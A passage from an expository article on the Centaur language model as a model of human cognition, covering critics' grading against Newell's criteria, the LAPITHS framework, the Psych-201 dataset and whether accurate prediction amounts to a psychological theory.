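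Binz's team had also applied Newell's twelve criteria and claimed that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues regraded it. They separated the transformer, which can learn almost anything during training, from Centaur as a finished product whose parameters no longer change. For the finished product their grades were:

| Does it meet the criterion? | Criteria |
|---|---|
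| Yes | Vast knowledge, coping with the unexpected, language |
| Perhaps | Combining knowledge |
| Unspecified | Real time, adaptive behaviour |
| No | Flexible behaviour, sense of self, learning, the brain |
| Unknown | Development, evolution |

Two of the refusals depend on what counts as learning. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during an experiment, but its predictions change as the text of the session grows to include more rewards and mistakes. Orr and colleagues count this text as extra input rather than learning. Someone who cares only about behaviour could call the change learning, but that is harder to defend given the runs in which Centaur ignored the swapped slot machines.

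They suggest giving people the text that Centaur reads, which Binz's team had not done. In the original go/no-go task, a person sees a colour flash up and has to press a key or hold back. In Psych-101, a line of text reports that "colour2" appeared and that the person pressed X in, say, 381 milliseconds. Nobody knows whether people who read such lines would behave like the people who saw the colours. If they did not, Centaur would be a model of a different task from the original one.

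### Grading the mechanism

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the claims for Centaur commit the "ascription fallacy". This is the mistake of explaining a machine's answers with the theory that explains people's answers because the two sets of answers match. LAPITHS, their framework for avoiding this, scores a model on how closely its inner workings match a psychological theory, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how closely its accuracy, errors and timing resemble a person's. The match with psychological theory normally counts for half of the total.

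They applied it to the two-step task. From research on how people play it, they derived three requirements of equal weight, and split the one about memory in two:

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its estimates after each reward | 1/3 | No |
| Works out choices from a map of which ship goes where | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps information from the first choice to the reward | 1/6 | Yes |
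| Has a memory as limited as a person's | 1/6 | No |

Centaur therefore gets one sixth of the marks for its mechanism. No transformer could get many more, whatever its behaviour, so a reader who knows the design learns little from the score. The score also depends on the standard theory of the two-step task being right, but one reason to build a new model is to test such theories.

For the second part of their argument, Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models, without fine-tuning, a description of the game and an example of how its rewards can change. The models' predictions of human choices came close to Centaur's, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers got the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times with its randomness setting at zero, and they warn that the figures are not strictly comparable with Centaur's.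 They also tested only 300 decisions. Still, if several unrelated systems can match Centaur here, its success on this task cannot be evidence for any particular mechanism, just as Townsend's straight lines could not show that people search one item at a time.

The same caution applies to the brain scans. Binz and colleagues found that the numbers inside Centaur predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than those inside Llama. When people read sentences, the improvement was tiny and not significant in any single layer. Orr and colleagues suspect that both the brain and the model reflect the structure of the task, which would produce a correlation between any two systems that perform it.

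### A larger dataset and a partial answer

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published its report. According to Orr and colleagues, the developers had already weakened their claim in the *Nature* paper, after presenting Centaur in the 2024 preprint as the first true unified model of human cognition. The *Nature* paper describes translating Centaur into a unified theory as "the next step".

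In May 2026 many of the same researchers, now joined by Almaatouq, released Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It has 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The project had aimed for 100 million choices by nearly a million people, according to its page, *Psych-201*. The new dataset still has about three and a half times as many participants as the old one, and it adds studies of children and of more countries.

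The team tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that it had never seen, and it predicted people better than the model it came from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This bears on one criticism, because it suggests that fine-tuning taught Centaur something about people in general and not only about the 160 experiments in its training data. But the team used the same kind of score as before, based on sessions that people had completed. That score does not separate the task from people's habits of choosing, and it does not test what Centaur does when it plays alone.

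Most of the paper is about ordinary language models. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text and then train it further to be a useful assistant or to reason correctly. In three families of models, this second stage almost always made predictions of human behaviour worse, most of all in reasoning and in experiments on language. The loss grew over successive generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, although the base models kept improving. A likely reason is that assistants learn to avoid the mistakes people make. General-purpose models may therefore become less useful as models of the mind as they become more capable.

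The paper also tested telling a language model a person's age, nationality, education and so on, which is a popular way of making it imitate that person. This hardly changed how well the model predicted the person, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

Other groups are also pooling data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a set of 210 studies in psychology, politics and economics, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. An AI agent did the conversion that Binz's team had done by hand, so such collections may soon grow much faster.

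### Whether a good predictor is a theory

Scientists disagreed about the value of these results. Russ Poldrack of Stanford told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these kinds of task "in a way that's just like a human subject". Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction "a red herring", because the team had used no theory of cognition to build the model.

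The case against calling Centaur a theory is that the same training method would have worked on almost any data. If a laboratory made up results for Sternberg's task in which people responded faster when they had more digits to remember, a language model could learn those too. ACT-R could not fit them without giving up its account of memory. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", since it is unclear which idea a failure would refute.

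Binz's team ran a test that seems to answer this. People in one study predicted the moves of human players and of an artificial player with similar statistics. Like them, Centaur predicted the human players well, at 64 percent, and the artificial player badly, at 35 percent. The trained model is therefore specific to human behaviour. But it became specific because the data were human, and the critics' complaint is about the training method. The trained model is enough for predicting what people will do, but explaining why they do it requires a reason for the data to have come out this way and not another.

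Centaur comes surprisingly close to Newell's third remedy, a single program for many small tasks. It covers 160 experiments, more than any cognitive architecture has. It also follows his rule against averaging over methods better than many models do, because it takes each person's own history as input. When it played the two-step task by itself, some runs showed model-free learning, some model-based learning, and some a mixture, as people do.

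But Newell wanted the single program for its control structure, which would narrow down the methods a person could be using. A transformer passes every text through the same fixed series of layers, and nobody claims that these layers correspond to steps in a person's mind. So it cannot show which method a person is using, and a psychologist who uses Centaur still has to follow Newell's first rule by other means. Binz and colleagues hope to look inside the network for the strategies it has learned and then test whether people use them. If that worked, prediction would have led to a theory consisting of the strategies they found.

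Their study of product ratings reached the same point more directly, and its result is a better candidate for a theory than Centaur is. It specifies the two strategies and how people combine them, and it would be wrong if people chose otherwise. But it covers only one experiment. Repeating the procedure for all 160 could produce 160 accurate formulas, each with its own parameters and no shared mechanism, which would add to the microtheories that Newell wanted to unify.
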